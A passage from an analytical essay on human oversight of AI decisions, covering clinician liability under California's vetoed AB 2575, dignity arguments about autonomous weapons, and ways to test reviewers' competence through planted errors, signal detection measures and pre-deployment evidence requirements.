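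In August, Khan said the bill would protect health workers from liability, but the final text gave them no immunity. If a developer was 80 per cent at fault for an injury and a nurse 20 per cent, the bill would have stopped the developer from avoiding its share by pointing to the nurse's failure to intervene. The developer could still have presented evidence of the nurse's share and shown that it had taken reasonable precautions, such as clearly warning the hospital about the system's limitations. The liability clause did not apply to malpractice suits against licensed clinicians who provide direct care.

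Another part of the bill would have made it safer for a nurse to disagree with the software, and blaming her for following it is fair only if she had a real option to disagree. Her employer could not have retaliated against her solely for overriding the system, or for relying on it, when she used her professional judgment. The employer also could not have defended itself by citing a policy that required her to defer to the output.

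The union National Nurses United said the bill would stop companies from scapegoating health workers. A coalition that included hospitals, physicians and health plans replied, in a letter published by the California Hospital Association, that clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility". It warned that the bill could harm patients by letting workers override a system without supervision. That concern is reasonable, since people who override machines also make mistakes, but the bill would still have required workers to meet the standard of care. The nurses objected to the arrangement that the coalition described, in which clinicians bear full responsibility.

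According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner, who would have enforced the ban on retaliation, lacked the expertise to decide questions of clinical standards. The bill did not require the Commissioner to make a final finding on those questions, though an investigator could hardly avoid them if a hospital said it had dismissed a nurse for poor care. The veto message did not discuss the liability clause.

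Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when they use such software. The governor's office presented the new health laws as "Empowering doctors to make the final call" (Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026)). California law already bars a company from defending itself by claiming that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but without AB 2575, the company can still try to argue that the clinician who had the final call broke the chain of causation.

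### Moving the cost of mistakes

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to go further than AB 2575. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. The AMA would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible when they require doctors to use a particular product that causes harmful errors.

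The AMA has a strong case when a doctor can't check a system's inputs, for example when the system bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results. But using a tool "as intended" could also mean accepting its advice without much thought, and a doctor with immunity would have less reason to look for errors. Utah's draft bill handles this better because it ties the clinician's protection to what she could reasonably have noticed.

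The AMA's broader framework leaves doctors with some duties. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that it gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that it also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Such clauses make one party to a contract cover another's legal losses, so a hospital could have to pay for a vendor's mistake even after a court had blamed the vendor.

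The framework's principle is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that for now it falls instead on healthcare providers, who remain the liable party in most US states. Doctronic, the company that runs Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, has obtained malpractice insurance, which he sees as a possible sign of change.

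Htin would change the standard of negligence instead. American courts often use a formula associated with Judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. If a hospital could fix a confusing warning screen for $200,000, and the fix would remove a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million loss, the hospital is negligent if it leaves the screen alone, because $200,000 is less than $500,000.

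The formula works badly for a doctor who has to check software that finds tumours in patterns no human can see. Her burden is close to infinite, so strictly applied, the formula would clear her. Htin's worry is that courts don't know what a reasonable overseer could have done, and may infer carelessness from the fact that an accident happened. He therefore proposes specific duties for the organisations around her:

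- The deployer would have to design the work around human abilities and train people on how the system fails.
- The developer would have to demonstrate that the system is robust. If it caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised risk-management standard.
- Both would have to monitor the system after release and report failures.

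This puts most of the burden on companies that can change the software or the working conditions. But a developer could rebut the presumption with documents showing that it followed a process, even if overseers still missed most of the errors. Htin considers strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a defect even if it wasn't at fault, but thinks it would discourage innovation. Strict liability would compensate victims more reliably and wouldn't depend on blaming the reviewer.

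### Killing and dignity

The argument from moral standing is best known from the debate about weapons. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a decision to kill, like a just verdict in court, requires a person to weigh the evidence and consider whether the killing or punishment is justified. Without this deliberation, he holds, the killing is arbitrary, even if the machine picked a lawful target.

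Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a related argument in a 2013 report that called for national moratoria on such weapons. Heyns wrote that a human being should decide whether to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. A machine can't do this because it doesn't understand what death means.

Neither argument depends on the machine being inaccurate, so both are hard to refute with data, but following either can mean accepting more deaths. Suppose autonomous weapons would kill eight civilians in a campaign where human-controlled weapons would kill ten. Someone who insists on human decisions for the sake of dignity must accept two more deaths. She can reply that some ways of killing are wrong regardless of how many people die, but the two additional victims also had dignity.

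Critics also doubt that a human decision makes death more dignified. A soldier killed by an artillery shell fired from 20 kilometres away probably never knew whether a person or a program had aimed it. People also kill out of revenge or panic, and Heyns's own report acknowledges that robots would not. Amanda Sharkey (2019) concludes in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that these weapons can offend against dignity in several ways but aren't unique in this. She advises their opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

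A defender can answer that the wrong lies in how the decision was made, not in what the victim experienced. On this view, somebody owed it to the soldier to consider whether he should die. But long-range artillery often fails this test too, since gunners may shell an area without considering anyone in particular. The defender must either condemn much of ordinary warfare or accept that a commander can meet the test by considering the attack as a whole. If that is enough, a commander who thinks carefully before sending an autonomous weapon into a valley might meet it too.

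Rushed approval is a problem for mandates based on this argument. If the disputed allegation that people spent 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's targets is right, a human approved each killing but hardly anyone considered the person targeted. Asaro's reasons for rejecting an autonomous weapon would apply to that procedure almost as strongly.

### A human decision in civil life

Supporters of human decisions make a similar argument about loans, jobs and welfare. Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, bases it on individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should judge each case on its own merits. A model scores an applicant by how similar people behaved, but a person can recognise a relevant fact the model's designers never anticipated. This is an argument for human judgment as much as for moral standing, so it weakens if the reviewer sees only the score.

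The law professor Aziz Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* against a general right of this kind, including the version in Article 22 of the GDPR. He considers four possible justifications and finds that none supports such a right across the board:

- *Accuracy.* Human decisions are often less accurate than a machine's.
- *Participation and reasons.* An agency can hear people and give them reasons when it uses a machine, and human officials sometimes do neither.
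- *Individual treatment.* People generalise too. A judge who thinks a defendant likely to reoffend is relying on experience of other defendants.
- *Effects on others.* Machine decisions can have harmful side effects for society, but so can human ones, and a right to a human decision is a poor way to prevent them.

Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which he thinks would usually deal better with concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. A person wrongly refused benefits might well prefer a decision from a good system to one from a tired official.

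Someone who believes that being judged by another person matters in itself can object that Huq looks for the value of moral standing in other things, such as accuracy and reasons. But they then have to explain which decisions require a human judge. Few people would feel wronged if a machine calculated their tax bill, while many might if a machine sentenced them to prison. The seriousness of the consequences can't fully explain the difference, because a diagnosis can matter more than a short prison sentence, and the FDA allows a machine to diagnose eye disease. Punishment differs because it also expresses condemnation, which arguably only a moral agent can do. Refusing someone credit doesn't condemn them, so moral standing is a much weaker reason to require a human in lending.

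### Whether people find human decisions fairer

Experiments give this view some support, but how much depends on the type of decision. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Min Kyung Lee (2018) asked people to judge workplace decisions attributed to either a manager or an algorithm. Participants rated the two as about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but thought the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating people. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found that people objected to algorithms in personnel decisions because the algorithms seemed to reduce a person to numbers and ignore context.

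However, in *In AI we trust?* (Araujo and colleagues, 2020), a Dutch survey, people often rated high-stakes automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), American participants thought human judges fairer than AI judges, but a hearing and an understandable decision from the AI judge could offset much of the difference. This suggests that people value human judges partly for the chance to speak and to understand the result.

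Most participants in these studies considered imaginary cases and answered before chatbots became common, so opinions may have changed. The studies also mostly compare a person with a machine, whereas a typical mandate adds a person to a machine's recommendation. People can also find a procedure fair when it isn't. If applicants feel better because a bank promises human review, and the reviewer never opens their files, the promise has misled them.

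### What each contribution asks of the reviewer

A reviewer who is there for moral standing needs to understand what the decision will do to the person, attend to that person's case, and have enough freedom to decide differently from the machine. She doesn't need to be more accurate than the machine, or to have a licence or training in statistics, but she must know enough about its output not to mistake it for a settled fact. Jurors, similarly, need no legal qualification but must listen to the evidence.

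An inspector can show that this attention was missing, for example when someone approves hundreds of cases in an hour, but it is harder to show that it was present. The inspector could ask the reviewer to explain a recent case without looking at the machine's reasons, or check that she heard from the person concerned, but a reviewer can recall every detail of a file without having taken the person seriously. If a human's mere presence is enough, compliance is easy to check, but the four-second signature also meets the requirement.

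Accountability requires more competence from reviewers than its supporters may expect. If competent, careful reviewers routinely miss a certain kind of error, it is unfair to blame one of them for missing it. Having someone to blame is therefore a weaker reason to keep reviewers who don't improve accuracy than it might seem. The clinicians in the knee-scan experiment failed to correct about a third of the AI's wrong diagnoses, and it would be unreasonable to call every one of those failures negligent. A reviewer can fairly answer for such an error only if she had the skill and information to catch it. Otherwise she can answer for her own diligence, such as whether she read the file, while the organisation answers for the result.

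An inspector can check much of this before anything goes wrong, including whether the reviewer can change the output, how much time she has, what she sees, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the machine. After a mistake, an affected person should be able to find out who made the decision and get reasons from them. If the reviewer had no power to prevent the mistake, investigators should look next at the people who designed her job.

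## How a law can specify competence and test the contribution

Most AI mandates give an inspector no standard of competence to apply and no test to run. A law can include both, and regulators of breast screening, airport security and airlines introduced them long ago for people whose mistakes are rare, serious and easy to overlook.

### Mammograms, baggage and engine failures

An American doctor needs more than a medical licence to read mammograms. The federal rules, set out in eCFR's *Quality standards*, first require certification in a relevant specialty or three months' training, then 60 hours of education and 240 mammograms read under supervision. To keep reading mammograms, she must read at least 960 in every 24 months and earn 15 education credits in every 36. She also needs eight hours' training before she reads images from a type of mammography that is new to her. If she reads too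 few, she must read more under supervision, up to 240, before she can work independently again.

The same rules also require each clinic to compare its doctors' findings with what happened to the patients at least once a year. The clinic must calculate three figures for each doctor and for the clinic as a whole: how many positive mammograms led to a cancer diagnosis within a year, how many cancers were found per 1,000 women screened, and how many women were called back for more images. If the clinic learns that a past patient has cancer, it must review her earlier mammograms.

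A certified inspector visits every clinic at least once a year, according to the FDA's *Mammography Quality Standards Act (MQSA) and MQSA Program* page. The FDA's *MQSA National Statistics* for early 2025 show that 76.7 per cent of inspections found no violation and 1.2 per cent found a violation of the most serious kind. The FDA reports that a centre in Monterey, California, lost its accreditation in December 2025 after it did not respond adequately to its accrediting body's concerns, and could no longer legally perform mammography.

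However, the annual audit has no pass mark. A doctor who finds half as many cancers as her colleagues breaks none of these rules, provided the clinic calculates her figures and tells her. When the FDA proposed the rules in the Federal Register (1996), it noted that no continuing test of competence in reading mammograms existed, and relied on training and experience instead. The audit is also unreliable for doctors who read few scans. At five cancers per 1,000 women, the rate under the standard procedure in the Swedish MASAI trial, a doctor who reads 960 scans would find about five on average. An average doctor would find two or fewer about one time in seven by chance.

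Airports get more data by using threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message saying that she caught the fictional item or missed it. Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, this can count as her recurrent training if the library holds at least 6,000 images and she spends at least a third of her working hours on the equipment. Otherwise she needs six hours of image training and testing every six months. At least every three years, the national authority or a body acting for it must recertify her, using a standard image test and an evaluation of her work. If she doesn't pass within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, she loses her authorisation to screen.

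Airline pilots take their tests openly. Under US federal rules, a captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months, and between those checks must take either another check or an approved simulator course. A government inspector or an approved check pilot, who may work for the captain's airline, presents emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off. A captain who fails a manoeuvre can receive extra training during the check and try again. A captain who still can't perform it must pass a check before the airline can use them again.

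The pilot's check tests what she can do when she expects trouble, whereas the fictional bomb tests whether a screener is paying attention during routine work. The screener's test is closer to what a loan officer or a doctor has to do when reviewing a machine's output. The mammography rules also set a minimum amount of practice at the task itself, as do US rules for airline pilots, who must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A law on AI could likewise require reviewers to decide some cases unaided every month, which would also help preserve the skill they need to disagree with the machine.

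### Spain's forced errors and an unfinished standard

Guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), suggests a way to test whether overseers have the "necessary competence" that the EU's AI Act requires but doesn't define. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that makes the system deliberately produce some wrong outputs. The deployer has its staff work through these outputs, both before the system goes live and later as training, and analyses how they respond.

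In one of AESIA's examples, a system that manages insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. Noticing the error isn't enough, because the patient needs the right dose. In another example, a system proposes an amount of public aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs.

AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. It also recommends training everyone who works with the system, assessing whether they have absorbed the training, and recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person took. These recommendations go well beyond the text of the Act. But the guidance is not binding, and it sets no number of errors, pass mark or consequence for failing, so a deployer could plant three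 obvious errors and report success when everyone catches them.

A European standard could eventually carry more weight, because a company that follows a standard formally recognised under the AI Act is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, lists an earlier draft, prEN 18229-1, as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The version in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the European standards bodies sent out for comment in May, covers only logging, and human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body published this draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. It was still a draft in mid-November.

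According to DIN's contents list, the new draft has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias" and clauses on the competency and independence of the people who check biometric matches, the two matters that the AI Act's rule on face matching leaves most open. No other group of reviewers has its own competency clause. DIN notes that the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may therefore affect the software company's product more than the bank's staffing. Outsiders also have trouble following how such standards are written. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure that the bodies writing them are more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

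### Four things an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) is a good starting point for a regulator who wants to define competence. It treats the purpose of oversight as reducing risk, and argues that a person can do this reliably only if she meets four conditions. A regulator would need different evidence for each condition.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Evidence that would show it |
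|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change the system or its effects | An override in a test copy changes the result in time, and managers let real overrides stand |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what to do | She tells planted errors from correct outputs with her usual screen and time |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive | Her results hold up late in a shift and on the busiest days |
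| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Her pay doesn't reward agreement, and her overrides don't favour one group |

Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes a person more likely to meet the four conditions, not as a condition itself. This is why a licence is such weak evidence that someone meets them. An expert radiologist with a broken override button has no causal power, and one who has been awake for 30 hours may lack self-control. Sterz and colleagues also hold that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for how she deals with the risk. If so, much of the evidence that she can exercise judgment is also evidence that it would be fair to hold her accountable.

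The conditions affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less, and felt less connected to the crash, than those who had one. The design of the job can also weaken the overseer's intentions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Someone who feels that way every day may stop trying, even if she was conscientious at the start.

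A duty to explain overrides should encourage care, but Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who must file a report for each one may leave a wrong output alone because she can't put her doubts into words. An employer could avoid discouraging overrides by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the machine.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, because stopping a factory robot and assessing a university application require different things. A legislature has to specify how much is enough if it wants inspectors to be able to find that someone falls short.

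### Five ways to look for the contribution

The right test depends on what the overseer is meant to do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A simulated breakdown tests takeover, as it does for pilots, and planted errors test detection. Testing the third aim requires comparing the pair with the system alone and the person alone.

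Five methods are practical in ordinary work, and each has a blind spot.

| Method | What it detects | How people can game it | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Failure to catch known kinds of error | Plant easy errors, or tip off colleagues | Moral standing |
| Independent second decisions | Errors that the machine and the reviewer both let through | Show the second person the first answer | Moral standing |
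| Override rates | Reviewers who never intervene, or do so constantly | Overturn a few cases at random | Judgment |
| Time records | Reviews too short to be real | Leave files open | Judgment |
| Outcome audits | Decisions that turned out badly | Leave out cases with missing or awkward results | Moral standing |

Override rates are the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to misread, because a skilled reviewer and one who overrides at random can have the same rate. Suppose a model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of its errors and overturns 2 per cent of its correct outputs will override it in 4.9 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02). So will a reviewer who overturns 4.9 per cent of all cases at random.

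Planted errors would immediately distinguish these two reviewers. But whoever plants the errors decides how many there are and what they look like, so the test can't show how often the machine is wrong in real use or whether it fails in ways nobody has imagined. Independent second decisions can help with both. Another qualified person decides a random sample of real cases without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's answer. This method is expensive, and because experts disagree, a regulator also has to know how often two of them would differ on the same case. Together, the two methods measure the machine's error rate, the reviewer's catch rate and her false override rate, which determine whether review removes more errors than it adds.

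Outcome audits can avoid relying on another person's opinion only when the correct answer later becomes known, as it often does for a mammogram but not for an essay or a refused loan.

A regulator could test accountability differently, by picking a past decision at random and checking whether the organisation can name the person who made it and whether she can give her own reasons for it. None of the five methods can test moral standing, because none measures whether the decision-maker took the person affected seriously.

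### How many errors to plant

Small tests measure a reviewer's catch rate imprecisely. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her rate in the test is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 36 to 81 per cent, so she could be missing most errors or catching four in five. If she catches 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. If a law required reviewers to catch at least half of all errors, an examiner could pass her with some confidence on the larger test, but not on the smaller one.

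If one case in 50 is planted and a reviewer sees 40 cases a day, she will need 250 working days to see 200 planted cases. Researchers have had the same problem measuring the performance of individual baggage screeners. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) recommends aggregating results to get a large enough sample, and using a large library of representative threats.

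An organisation can get an answer sooner by pooling its reviewers' results. Ten reviewers who each see 20 planted cases provide 200 results in about five weeks. That is enough to judge whether the job, as designed, lets people catch errors, but not enough to justify dismissing any one reviewer. For most mandates the pooled figure is more useful than individual scores, because a badly designed screen or an impossible caseload affects every reviewer.

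Planting more errors would speed up the test but distort it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in simulated X-ray images. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Frequent planted errors would therefore probably overstate a reviewer's catch rate in ordinary work. However, a steady supply of planted errors may also keep her alert to real ones.

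### Why false overrides count too

A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything, so the test must also include correct outputs and measure how many she overturns. Signal detection theory describes how her rate of catching errors is related to her rate of overturning correct outputs.

The theory treats each output as producing some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs tend to produce more of it than right ones, but the two ranges overlap. She overrides whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors and also spoils more correct outputs, without having become any better at telling them apart. In the simplest version, her ability to tell them apart is

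*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d′* of zero means that she can't distinguish wrong outputs from right ones at all. The table applies this to three reviewers of a system that gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | *d′* | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
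| Suspicious | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 200 |
| Restrained | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 140 |
| Indiscriminate | 80% | 80% | 0 | 680 |

If a law required a catch rate of 75 per cent, the suspicious reviewer, who leaves the number of errors unchanged, would pass, and so would the indiscriminate one, who more than triples it. The restrained reviewer would fail, although she is the only one of the three who reduces errors. She and the suspicious reviewer are almost equally good at spotting errors and differ mainly in how readily they act. A hospital or bank should choose between them according to the harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the suspicious reviewer is the better choice, and an employer could reasonably train the restrained reviewer to intervene more.

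A regulator should therefore set a limit for each rate, and test the limit on false overrides with a separate sample of correct outputs. If a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of its errors, the break-even rate for false overrides is about 3.2 per cent of correct outputs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that she is below that rate, she would have to review 94 correct outputs without overriding any, and experts would first have to confirm that all 94 were correct.

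### Objections to testing people at work

Testing costs money because experts have to write realistic errors and agree on the right answers, and staff have to review cases that aren't real. One planted case in every 50 adds about 2 per cent to the reviewers' workload. The library of test cases costs more than the reviewing, but an employer can use it with many reviewers if it replaces items before they become familiar. Exam boards already pay for similar checks when they slip pre-marked scripts into examiners' queues. A small clinic could not easily do this alone, which is a reason for the software provider to supply the test cases, as AESIA suggests. But the provider has an interest in errors that are easy to catch, which is a reason for someone else to check the cases.

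Hidden tests also involve deceiving staff. An employer can reduce the deception by telling everyone that some cases are planted and what the results are for, without identifying those cases. Airport screeners work under these terms, and they learn within moments that a threat was fictional. Some deception remains, and people may resent it. But a test that reviewers know they are taking can't entirely replace a hidden one, because the aim is partly to find out whether they pay attention when nobody seems to be checking.

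The risk to real people is more serious. A false dose could reach a patient if the doctor misses it and a nurse acts on it, and a planted emergency could delay care for somebody else. AESIA's answer is to keep forced errors out of live systems, which is clearly right for insulin. To test an officer with a refusal letter, a bank could invent the applicant and have the software block the letter after the officer signs it, so nobody is wrongly refused. The block can fail, so a regulator should want it tested before anyone plants an error in live work.

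Reviewers may also object that an employer could use their catch rates, seconds per file and override patterns to discipline them or set quotas. That would be unfair, and it would also make the measurements less reliable, since staff who fear for their jobs have good reason to share lists of planted cases. A law could limit the use of individual results to training and decisions about who is fit to review, and give regulators pooled figures. Reviewers could still lose the role, as baggage screeners and pilots can, because a competence test with no possible consequence would not protect anyone. But when most of a team misses the same planted error, the employer should change the system or the working conditions before it blames anyone.

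### Evidence before use

These tests apply when an organisation is already using the system or is about to. Green proposes an earlier requirement, that a government agency justify a high-stakes algorithm and its oversight before use. Without evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned, the starting assumption would be that they can't.

The agency would work through a series of questions:

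1. Is this a use that no accuracy or oversight could make acceptable? Some campaigners say this of predictive policing. If so, the agency may not use the algorithm.
2. How much does the decision depend on human discretion, and how trustworthy is the algorithm? If discretion matters a great deal and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If discretion matters little and the algorithm is reliable, it can do most or all of the work.
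3. In the cases between these extremes, do people make better decisions with the algorithm? Until experiments show that they do, people should continue to decide alone.

The experiments would begin in a laboratory with members of the public, who are quick to recruit and can expose obvious problems, and then move on to practitioners. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would keep collecting data, for instance to see whether staff override it more often for one racial group than for another. The agency would also need public approval. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

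None of the 41 policies that Green collected required anyone to test people and the algorithm together before use. Under most mandates, when the evidence is bad, the reviewer keeps working and takes the blame for what she misses. Green's proposal would instead stop the agency from using the algorithm. Staff would still be accountable to some extent, but not for failing at a task that nobody should have expected them to perform.

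The plan has weaknesses. Results from before adoption apply to one version of the software and to people who knew they were in an experiment. A software update, a rising caseload or reviewers growing bored over a year could make those results obsolete, so an agency would still need to use planted errors or second decisions after adoption. Councillors may not be able to tell a good experiment from a bad one, and an agency that designs its own has an incentive to make it easy to pass. Independent testers would help, much as American bank regulators expect a model's critics to be independent of its developers. The plan is also designed for public bodies. A private bank has no electorate, so its regulator would have to judge the evidence.

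An agency whose reviewers failed the test could redesign their work and test them again, return the decision to people, or ask for permission to automate it openly. It could no longer present the reviewers as a safeguard against errors it knew they missed.
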